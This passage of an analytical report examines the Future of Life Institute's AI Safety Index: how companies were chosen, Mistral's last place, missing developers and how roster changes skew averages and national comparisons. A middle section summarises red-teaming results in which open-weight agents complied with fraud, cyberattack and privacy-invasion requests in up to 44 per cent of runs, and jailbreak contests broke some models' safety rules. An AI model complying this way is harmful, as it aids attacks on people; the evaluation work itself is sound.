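| Safety frameworks | 2.45 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Existential safety | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.80 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Information sharing | 2.28 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 1.54 |

All three Chinese companies were furthest behind on safety frameworks, which are voluntary public documents. DeepSeek and Alibaba were much closer on current harms, where DeepSeek scored 1.67, compared with 1.77 for OpenAI and 1.33 for Meta. Four of the seven indicators in that category are benchmarks that outsiders can run without a company's help. This supports the critics, because the gap is smaller where the evidence doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish. Z.ai is an exception because it trailed by about as much on current harms as on risk assessment.

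But the institute can reasonably reply that the benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, gives honest answers and treats people fairly. They provide little evidence of whether the company has tested for the most dangerous capabilities, and China has no binding national rules yet that require such tests. A company that has done them could publish a summary or answer the survey, as Z.ai has shown. A model that can help make a biological weapon is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based, which is a reason to hold every developer to the same standard.

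Evidence from outside the index also suggests that the lack of disclosure is real. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including these three, had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The review covered only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how far they are behind American ones.

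Reviewers may eventually have better evidence from China. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have started building a state-led benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Published results would help reviewers grade current harms, but would be much less useful for grading risk assessment and existential safety, in which all three companies received an F in July 2026.

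## Mistral's late entry and the developers still left out

The FLI roster included no European company until July 2026, although Mistral had been an obvious candidate for two years. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and both Stanford and SaferAI rated it before the first FLI edition. The institute has never explained why it left Mistral out, but its rules for each edition suggest a reason.

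The institute gave global representation as a reason for rating Zhipu and, from July 2025, DeepSeek. It could have added Mistral for the same reason, but in practice it applied that reason only to Chinese companies. The December 2025 edition relied on Arena's top ten models, and no Mistral model was in the reconstructed ranking for that October.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute changed its selection rule to include at least one company from each of the "three leading AI continents", by which it means North America, Europe and Asia.

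### Whether Mistral qualified on capability

Mistral almost certainly needed the continental rule to get onto the roster. The institute doesn't state Mistral's rank or which criterion it met, but on 8 April 2026, three days before the snapshot, ten companies had a model ranked above Mistral's best on Arena. Four of them (ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Baidu and Xiaomi) were not on the roster. The institute also accepts companies that once deployed the most capable models and are still investing, but Mistral had no model in Arena's top ten on any of the five dates examined earlier.

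Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave Mistral's newer model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, a score of 38 on its index. That was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, but lower than those of open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Mistral would therefore probably still need Europe's reserved place if the institute switched from Arena to benchmark scores. Large 4 did best on a cybersecurity test, so its middling overall score doesn't show that it is harmless.

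The sentence stating the continental rule ends with a garbled clause about retaining companies that met the other criteria for the previous index. If the institute meant this as a separate rule, it would explain why Z.ai and Alibaba stayed in the index in July 2026, when their best models ranked around 14th and 15th. It would also have covered DeepSeek, which the institute counted as qualifying in October 2025, so DeepSeek wouldn't have needed its special exception. It can't explain Mistral's entry, because Mistral wasn't in the previous index.

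### Mistral's grade

Mistral came last of the nine companies, with a score of 0.33, an F. It got a D- for information sharing and an F in the other five domains. A D- needs at least 0.7 points and a D needs 1.0, so its other five scores must have averaged between about 0.2 and 0.26. Some reviewers therefore gave it more than an F in at least one of those domains.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks. The two companies' letter grades differed only in the current harms domain, where DeepSeek got a D-. Reviewers gave Mistral some credit for signing safety commitments, but the company had no published framework for them to grade. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance. Reviewers also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down, and sometimes dismissing, the risks of frontier AI.

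The institute emailed its survey to companies on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Mistral didn't answer, so reviewers had only public material, which is limited. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, for example, scores the company zero on explaining how it crawls the web for training data.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each came last in the first edition that included them. One likely reason is that none of them has ever returned the survey. Another is that the institute began with the companies it expected to lead the field, which also tend to publish more about safety. Alibaba has since risen to sixth, so a newcomer can move up, but companies not yet rated would probably start near the bottom too.

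### Reactions to the grade

Mistral doesn't seem to have replied publicly to its grade. But in a CNBC interview in late September 2026, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused leading AI companies of using the American safety debate to cover up their "negligence", according to Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that Mensch also said Mistral would not slow down.

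In the interview, Mensch said little about how Mistral would control a very capable system, which reviewers had wanted the company to explain. But he wasn't discussing the index, and calling rivals negligent doesn't mean he denies that AI is dangerous.

The institute listed Mistral's result among its key findings as "European dissonance", because the EU leads in regulating AI safety while its top AI company came last. News coverage gave the result less emphasis. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* mentioned Mistral's last place only after Anthropic's first place, Meta's rise and xAI's fall.

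### The continental rule

The rule sets a minimum number of companies for each continent. North America already had five and Asia had three, so in July 2026 the rule made a difference only for Europe. It guarantees Europe a place however far its best developer falls behind.

Chinese companies already fill Asia's place, so the rule does not help other Asian developers get rated, including Naver in South Korea, Sakana in Japan, AI21 Labs in Israel and G42 in the Gulf. G42 came third in SaferAI's ratings. Africa, South America and Oceania have no reserved place, though the institute plans to cover more regions and companies as the frontier changes.

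The institute also seems to assign companies to continents by their owners, since it doesn't count Google DeepMind, in London, as European.

#### The case for a European place

Including a company because of its region is most useful to regulators and buyers. The EU's AI Office can now enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Mistral is the most capable developer based in the EU. The grading sheets show what Mistral and eight competitors have and haven't published on 37 indicators, and the Office could use them to decide what to ask.

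Some European buyers want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, and they have few alternatives to Mistral. Knowing that Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI doesn't help them much. Some may be buying for sensitive uses, because Mistral develops defence applications and presents them as a matter of European sovereignty. According to the index, Mistral also disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy them.

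#### The case against

The institute grades Mistral as a frontier developer, although Mistral hasn't met the frontier test. Some of the indicators cover work that a company well behind the leaders has less need to do. One covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. Another covers strategies for keeping control of systems that exceed human abilities.

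This objection would be stronger if Mistral had scored well in other areas. None of the nine companies ran human uplift trials on the models the institute selected, and six got an F for existential safety, so neither explains why Mistral came last. Mistral also failed the current harms category, which relies heavily on benchmarks that apply to any chatbot.

The rule is harder to defend to readers who want to know about the most capable developers. They get a grade for Mistral but none for ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Baidu or Xiaomi, which all ranked above it on the institute's own leaderboard. The institute could limit confusion by stating beside each company's name whether it qualified by capability, region or exception.

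### Which developers are missing

The institute doesn't publish a list of the companies it considered and rejected, although it explained in 2025 why it left out Safe Superintelligence. The reasons in this table are therefore inferences.

| Developers | Likely reason for absence | Rule that could bring them in |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi | No model in Arena's top ten in April 2026, and three Chinese companies already on the roster | Benchmark scores, or a limit on companies instead of models |
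| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | Better known for cloud services and chips than for leading models of their own | Customers, or a published safety framework |
| Cohere, AI21 Labs, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines | Smaller or more specialised, and not near the top of Arena | A published framework (Cohere), a transparency report (AI21 Labs) or open weights (Thinking Machines) |
| Safe Superintelligence | No released model when the institute considered it | Training compute, if outsiders could find out the figure |

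SvelteBench, a small coding benchmark, lists models from Amazon, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, so a lack of releases won't explain most of these absences in the next edition.

#### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has the strongest case for inclusion based on capability. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, about ten days after the institute published its latest index. Kimi, the company's product site, lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Three days after the unveiling, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because high demand had left it short of computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days so that other organisations could run the model themselves.

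In October, Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored higher on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index than the latest models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta, and higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra then held the record on Epoch AI's separate index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but a developer whose model outscored OpenAI's flagship in October is clearly near the frontier.

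The institute could still miss Moonshot if it used only Arena's general text leaderboard, where neither Moonshot nor OpenAI had a model in the top fifteen in November 2026. Selecting companies by benchmark scores would include Moonshot, as would selecting the top ten companies instead of the top ten models. Selecting the top ten companies would have included Moonshot even in April, when its best model ranked 25th.

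#### ByteDance, MiniMax and NVIDIA

In the spring, ByteDance would have qualified in more ways than Moonshot. It was one of the top ten companies on Arena and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had passed the EU's compute threshold.

The case for rating MiniMax based on capability is weaker, but it signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework. An index that rated every signatory would include it, along with Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere. That rule would suit an index that measures whether companies keep their promises.

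NVIDIA would qualify under a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would also qualify under SaferAI's rule, because NVIDIA has published a framework. Ranking companies by how many people use their models might leave it out, because NVIDIA's importance to AI comes mostly from its chips.

### Whether the missing developers have weaker safeguards

Leaving out near-frontier developers of open-weight models would be a serious gap if their safeguards were the weakest, and there are good reasons to suspect they are. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the general concern, and three new sets of test results allow a closer look at it.

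Arena published its first safety ranking of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 3 December 2026. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the method. From about 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet, and other models judged whether the model had actually helped.

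On average, the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, at 3.6 per cent, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4 per cent. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2 per cent. The two best models and the worst all came from developers the FLI index doesn't rate.

Repeating requests helped, and M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3 per cent of them at least once in five attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 44.2 per cent chance of success, that figure would have been about 95 per cent, so the model must refuse some requests quite consistently. Models that started by using a tool complied in 26.9 per cent of runs, compared with 2.1 per cent for those that started by writing a reply.

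Arena hasn't yet tested closed models this way, so its ranking can't show whether open-weight models are worse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers both kinds. In a November 2026 contest, participants tried to get 24 models to break their safety rules. They succeeded in 11.4 per cent of attempts against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest to break, and in 0.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst in a new tracker, probably Gray Swan's.

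Some of the difference between open and closed models comes from how people can use them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models without the separate filters a company might add. This fairly tests what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but it may make the model look worse than it is for people who use it through a well-run service.

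The evidence only partly supports the worry about a gap. Moonshot did fairly well, so it would be wrong to assume that every open-weight developer left out is careless. NVIDIA's result also shows that the problem isn't confined to Chinese or small companies. But the large difference between Moonshot and MiniMax matters to anyone choosing between their models, and the FLI index doesn't cover it.

Several developers of open-weight models score badly on the index. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the top four companies are American with closed models, while Mistral and the Chinese open-weight labs are lower down. The institute's Max Tegmark and Sabina Nong both warned him against a simple interpretation, since xAI, an American company with closed models, scored close to DeepSeek. Tegmark said the leaders might be ahead because they are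 American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest. Adding more open-weight developers to the index, especially American ones such as Thinking Machines and NVIDIA, would help to separate these explanations.

### What it would cost to add them

Each added company would mean more work for the institute's staff and its panel. Adding Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu would require evidence on 37 indicators per company, or 185 in total, and at least 90 more grades if three reviewers graded each company in all six domains. The grading sheets for nine companies already fill about 85 pages. Reviewers received them on 3 June 2026, and the institute published the results about five weeks later.

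How much work language adds depends on which companies the institute picks. The institute already gathers evidence in Chinese and gives reviewers a guide to Chinese rules, so adding a fourth Chinese company would take less work than adding a first Korean or Japanese one. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA would take even less, because they publish mainly in English and SaferAI has already scored their frameworks on the criteria that the institute borrows for one of its six domains. The extra work is therefore a poor reason for leaving out the large American companies.

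Thin documentation is a bigger obstacle with the Chinese developers. The SemiAnalysis study covered nine companies, according to China Economic Review, and six of them (ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun) are missing from the FLI index. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models. With so little to read, reviewers would probably give these companies an F in several domains, as they did with Mistral. Those grades would show that the companies disclose very little, but not which is the most dangerous.

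Outside testers may fill some of the gap. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is a safety evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, agreed its payment in advance, and reports that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The FLI panel may discount the assessment somewhat, since it has criticised Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying their outside testers. But DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment in July because reviewers had almost nothing to assess, and they will now have a detailed document. Moonshot or MiniMax could commission similar assessments.

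Concordia AI also runs a separate service that monitors frontier AI risks. Like the projects from Arena, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, it can help show how models behave, but it doesn't answer questions about a company's whistleblowing policies or who in the company can stop a release.

The institute could use such results to cover more companies without grading them in full. It could keep grading its present roster on all six domains and publish a longer list graded only on current harms, where four of the nine indicators are benchmarks that outsiders can run. Moonshot, MiniMax and NVIDIA would fit easily on that list, and the panel would give each added company one grade instead of six.

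## How the roster changes averages, ranks and national comparisons

If the institute added Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and all five scored 0.33, as Mistral did, the average score on the index would fall from 1.27 to 0.94, even though no company had become less careful. The three companies the institute has added since 2024 have together already lowered the average by slightly more than that.

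### Scores in all four editions

The table gives every overall score that the Future of Life Institute has published in its index. The institute's scorecards don't include an industry average, so the averages in the last two rows are simple means of the published scores.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
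| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| **Average, full roster** | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| **Average, first six companies** | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The full roster's average score is almost the same as in 2024, but the average for the six companies that the institute has rated from the start rose from 1.25 to 1.63. The medians differ even more. Both were 1.22 in 2024, and by July 2026 the median had fallen to 0.88 for the full roster and risen to 1.67 for the first six.

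Mistral's arrival accounts for about two-fifths of the latest fall of 0.28 in the average score. The eight companies rated in both editions averaged 1.556 in December 2025 and 1.393 in July 2026, a fall of 0.16. Including Mistral lowers the July average to 1.274, a further fall of 0.12.

The same method works for the earlier editions:

| Change in the full-roster average | From companies already rated | From the newcomer | Total |
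|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 to July 2025 (DeepSeek joins) | +0.32 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| July 2025 to Dec 2025 (Alibaba joins) | +0.24 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Dec 2025 to July 2026 (Mistral joins) | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Whole period, before rounding | +0.39 | −0.37 | +0.02 |

Changes at companies already on the roster raised the average by 0.39, but adding three companies lowered it by 0.37, almost cancelling the gain.

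An average of the first six companies will become less representative as other developers catch up with them. One alternative is to start from the first edition's 1.25 and add only the average change among companies already rated, which gives 1.25, 1.57, 1.81 and 1.65 for the four editions. Each newcomer then counts from its second edition. Statisticians use a similar method, called chain-linking, for price indices when the products in shops change.

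The rise among the first six was also uneven. OpenAI gained 0.96 points, Meta 0.67, Anthropic 0.53 and Google DeepMind 0.46, while xAI lost 0.10 and Zhipu lost 0.23.

#### Changes in the indicators and the panel

These comparisons treat a point in 2024 as equal to a point in 2026, which is only roughly true. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, then 33, 35 and 37. It also moved some between domains. Lobbying, for example, counted towards communication in 2024, governance in July 2025 and information sharing from December 2025. The institute included an indicator on military use in the first edition, dropped it from the next two and restored it in July 2026.

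The penalty for ignoring the 2024 survey also had a small effect. It took one grade step, about a third of a point, off one of six domains, which lowered a company's overall score by roughly 0.05 points. Four of the first six companies could have received the penalty, so it lowered the average for all six by at most about 0.04 points. The institute's decision to drop the penalty could account for up to a tenth of the rise in that average.

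The panel has changed as well. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell are the only people who have served on it for all four editions. Between December 2025 and July 2026, two reviewers left, one joined, and the scores of seven of the eight returning companies fell. A stricter panel could explain part of the drop. The institute can check this by comparing the grades of the six reviewers who served both times, but nobody else can, because individual grades are confidential.

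### Why newcomers have come last

DeepSeek came last of seven in July 2025, Alibaba last of eight in December 2025, and Mistral last of nine in July 2026. If each newcomer had been equally likely to finish in any place, the chance of all three coming last would have been 1 in 504, so luck is a poor explanation.

One possible reason is that the institute started with the most capable developers and has been working down to companies that do less safety work. This fits Mistral, which had a weaker model than ten other companies in April 2026, but it fits DeepSeek and Alibaba much less well. DeepSeek and Meta both had models in Arena's top ten in April 2025, but DeepSeek scored far below Meta that July. Alibaba had a model in the reconstructed top ten for October 2025, yet it scored lower than xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek, which had none. The newcomers do have less safety work to show, since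 none of them has published a framework, but this has little to do with how capable their models are.

#### The survey

None of the newcomers has answered the institute's survey, although they have had six opportunities between them.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer | Full roster | First six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
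| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | 5 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | 5 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places. In July 2026 they averaged 1.83, and the four that didn't answer averaged 0.58.

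Answering the questions earns a company little credit directly. It is one of ten indicators in one domain, so if reviewers weighted them equally, going from zero to an A+ on it would add 0.07 points to the overall score. The evidence in the answers probably matters more. Sixteen of the roughly 35 questions are about whistleblowing, which is also the subject of three of the four governance indicators. Mistral finished 0.14 points behind DeepSeek, and raising Mistral's governance score by one full letter would have added 0.17 to its overall score. Good answers could have moved it out of last place, if it had policies to report.

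Scores have also tended to change with participation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta rose by 0.78, 0.03, 0.32 and 0.22 points respectively in the edition in which each first answered the index's questions. xAI fell by 0.52 when it stopped answering in July 2026. But DeepSeek rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55 without ever answering, so scores can change this much for other reasons. Anthropic ranked highest in the first two editions without answering, because it had already published so much. Companies with good practices may simply be more willing to answer.

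#### The rubric

Another explanation is that the indicators suit the companies the institute had in mind when it first wrote them. Mistral takes roughly this view. When asked about its grade, it told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that use them decide how to deploy them and which safety controls to add. It made a similar complaint to the news agency AFP, according to eNCA.

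At least one indicator in the rubric is hard for developers of open-weight models to satisfy. It measures whether companies stop customers from removing safeguards through further training, and is one of nine indicators on current harms. With equal weights, full marks on it would add only 0.08 points to Mistral's score, leaving the company last at 0.41. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher. Releasing weights also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

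Being on the first roster hasn't guaranteed good grades either. Meta came last in 2024, and Zhipu lost almost half its score when the institute revised the indicators in 2025. Newcomers have improved little with practice. DeepSeek is only 0.10 points above its first score after three editions, and Alibaba is 0.11 below its first score after two. Not knowing what earns points is therefore probably not the main reason newcomers did badly.

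Other ratings suggest that the choice of indicators still matters. In Stanford's 2025 transparency index, DeepSeek scored one point higher than Meta, and all three newcomers scored higher than xAI, so they don't come last on every measure. The most likely explanation for their places on the FLI index is that they publish little about safety and have not used the survey to disclose more.

### How ranks can mislead

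Z.ai's score fell from 1.12 in December 2025 to 0.88 in July 2026, but it ranked fifth both times because xAI dropped below it and Meta moved above it. The roster also grew from eight companies to nine, so someone who looked only at ranks might think Z.ai had improved slightly.

DeepSeek has moved off the bottom of the table only because newcomers have finished below it. Among the seven companies rated since July 2025, it has come last every time.

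A score of 0.65 put Meta last in December 2024 and xAI seventh of nine in July 2026. Both companies received an F, so in this case the letter grade is more informative than the rank.

Ranks also make tiny differences look meaningful. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba in July 2026 is smaller than the effect of one reviewer changing one grade. If four reviewers graded a domain and one raised a company from a D to a D+, its overall score would rise by 0.0125. Letter grades have a similar problem near the boundaries. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's 2.28 points a C on the July 2026 scorecard but a C+ in the text about the results.

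### Testing the national and regional claims

The Future of Life Institute concluded from its July 2026 scores that inadequate safety is a global problem and that Europe shows a "dissonance" between strong regulation and Mistral's last place.

One of the five American-owned companies failed, as did one of the three Chinese companies and the only European one, so Europe's failure rate of 100 per cent is based on a single company. These results show that poor safety practices aren't confined to one part of the world, but not how common they are in each region.

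Earlier editions would have led to different conclusions by the same reasoning:

| Edition | American-owned average | Chinese average | European average | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.28 (5 companies) | 1.11 (1) | – | Meta |
| July 2025 | 1.76 (5) | 0.50 (2) | – | Zhipu, DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | 1.87 (5) | 1.04 (3) | – | None |
| July 2026 | 1.78 (5) | 0.74 (3) | 0.33 (1) | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |

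The only companies to fail were American in December 2024 and Chinese in July 2025. No company failed at the end of 2025, but by summer 2026 the failing companies came from several countries.

#### If one company stood for the United States

Europe is represented by one company. If the United States were too, its score would depend heavily on which company was chosen. With Anthropic alone, the American score in July 2026 would be 2.66, more than three times China's average of 0.74. With xAI alone, it would be 0.65, below China's average. The scores of the five American-owned companies span 2.01 points, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

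Europe's figure would be just as sensitive to a second company. If the institute had rated another European developer and given it 1.15 points, a little more than Meta scored in December 2025, Europe's figure would have equaled China's.

Google DeepMind, already on the roster, may be such a company. When the Future of Life Institute explained in July 2025 why Chinese companies might score lower, it described the others as based in the United States and the United Kingdom. Counting Google DeepMind as European would raise Europe's July 2026 average from 0.33 to 1.17, well above China's, and lower the American average only to 1.73. Classifying it as American is defensible, since Google ultimately controls it, but a regional finding shouldn't depend so heavily on that choice.

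#### The American lead over China

The comparison between the United States and China depends less on which companies are included. In July 2026, the American-owned company scored higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American-owned company with a Chinese one. The exceptions were xAI's pairings with Z.ai and Alibaba.

The gap between the two averages grew from 0.17 points in December 2024 to 1.04 in July 2026, and the changing roster explains only a small part of this. If Zhipu had remained the only Chinese company, the gap would still have grown to 0.90.

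Most of the American lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which averaged 2.32 in July 2026. Meta and xAI averaged 0.99, much closer to the Chinese companies' 0.74. In December 2025, the averages for Meta and xAI and for the Chinese companies differed by only about 0.10 points, so an index without the three leaders would have shown little difference between the countries.

#### What Mistral's grade says about EU law

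Mistral's score is weak evidence that European regulation hasn't worked, though readers may draw that conclusion from the "dissonance" finding. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

EU law also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so it should affect American companies' grades too. The Future of Life Institute reports in the same edition that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached. A better test of EU law would compare all the companies it covers before and after enforcement began.

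### What absolute grading protects

Reviewers grade on an absolute scale, as the Future of Life Institute has asked them to since the first edition, so adding a company shouldn't change the other companies' grades. If reviewers graded on a curve, every weak newcomer would raise the others' grades.

Even when each company is graded on an absolute scale, statements about the group depend on which companies are included. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed as a key finding that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. The same three companies would have been half of the first roster and would be a third of the current one.

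Growth in the roster can also hide progress:

| Practice | Earlier edition | July 2026, full roster | July 2026, first six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 3 of 6 (December 2024) | 5 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Answered the survey | 2 of 6 (December 2024) | 5 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Published a whistleblowing policy | 1 of 7 (July 2025) | 2 of 9 | 2 of 6 |

The share of rated companies with a published framework has risen only slightly since 2024, from 50 to 56 per cent. Among the first six companies rated, it rose from 50 to 83 per cent, and only Z.ai still has not published one. The share answering the survey seems to have fallen since December 2025, from 63 to 56 per cent, although five of the first six answered both times.

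Findings about the highest scores depend much less on the roster, because adding a weak company can't change them. The institute found that no company earned higher than a C+ overall or a D+ for existential safety. These are arguably its most important results, because they mean that even the leaders fall well short.

#### Whether reviewers are swayed by the other companies

Reviewers who grade several companies together may find it hard not to compare them, and their published comments include comparisons. In July 2026 they found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. The institute also compares companies in its advice. In July 2025 it urged several of them to match OpenAI's standard on whistleblowing. These comparisons don't prove that the grades were relative, since a reviewer can mention a rival while applying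 a fixed standard.

The scores show no clear contrast effect, in which a weak newcomer makes the other companies look better and so raises their scores. Scores rose for five of the six returning companies when DeepSeek joined and for six of seven when Alibaba joined, but fell for seven of eight when Mistral joined. The indicators, the panel and the companies' own practices were changing at the same time, so a modest effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

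The institute could easily reduce the risk by asking reviewers to finish grading the returning companies before they see a newcomer's evidence. To measure the effect, it could give half the reviewers the newcomer's evidence first and compare the two groups' grades for the returning companies. With seven reviewers, only a large effect would be detectable in a single edition, but the institute could pool results across editions.

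### How journalists have presented the results

Some news reports have emphasised findings that don't depend much on the roster. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), a Reuters story about the December 2025 edition, compared companies with emerging standards instead of with each other. It named Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta among those that fell short but gave no scores or ranks, so readers couldn't tell that Anthropic scored more than twice as high as Meta or xAI.

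Fortune (2025) highlighted existential safety, in which every company got a D or an F. That would have been true without the newcomers too. Fortune also reported that few grades were above a C, a finding that depends more on which companies are rated. Eleven of the 48 domain grades were above a C, all of them for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without DeepSeek and Alibaba, the share would have been 11 of 36.

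National comparisons are more sensitive to the roster. The Independent's report that Chinese companies had the lowest grades in December 2025 was true only of DeepSeek and Alibaba, both of which the institute had added since the first edition. In July 2026 Axios repeated the institute's point that the United States, China and Europe each had one failing company, but didn't mention that Europe had only one company on the list.

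Axios warned readers that several reviewers share the institute's strong concerns about catastrophic risk. This could lower the grades overall, but it is less likely to explain the differences between companies, because the same panel graded them all.

Reports can also misstate ranks. The AFP story that eNCA published put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in July 2026, but Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek was eighth. Earlier, the same story had correctly placed xAI seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek.

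The survey has also caused some confusion. Cumming's press release for the December 2025 edition said that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Five was a new high, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not answered before. Seven months later, Max Tegmark told Axios that companies must care, because more than half had answered. Five of the six companies rated from the start had answered, up from two in 2024, which would have supported his point better.

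### Reporting practices that would help

The institute's most useful change would be to publish an average for returning companies beside any average for the whole roster. In July 2026 it could have reported that the average for the eight returning companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and that Mistral joined with a score of 0.33. Journalists can work this out from two scorecards in a few minutes.

The roster will affect the average again if DeepSeek leaves now that its extra edition is over. Removing it from the July 2026 scores would raise the average from 1.27 to 1.38, which a careless reader could mistake for progress. Counts also need context about the roster. "Five of nine companies have a framework" is much more informative if readers also know that none of the three newcomers has one.

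The institute should also publish its selection rule, including a numerical cut-off and the snapshot date, before it looks at the rankings. Readers would then have less reason to suspect that it chose a company because its grade would make a good headline.

If an index listed the companies it considered and rejected, with a short reason for each, readers could judge how the results might have differed. Stanford's team came close in 2025, when it named nine of the ten developers it had contacted but not scored.

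The institute should not draw a conclusion about a region from one company. "Mistral came last" is accurate and gives European regulators a good reason to look into the company, but a claim about Europe would need ratings of several European developers. If the institute can find only one that is close enough to the frontier to rate, it should say so instead of making the claim.
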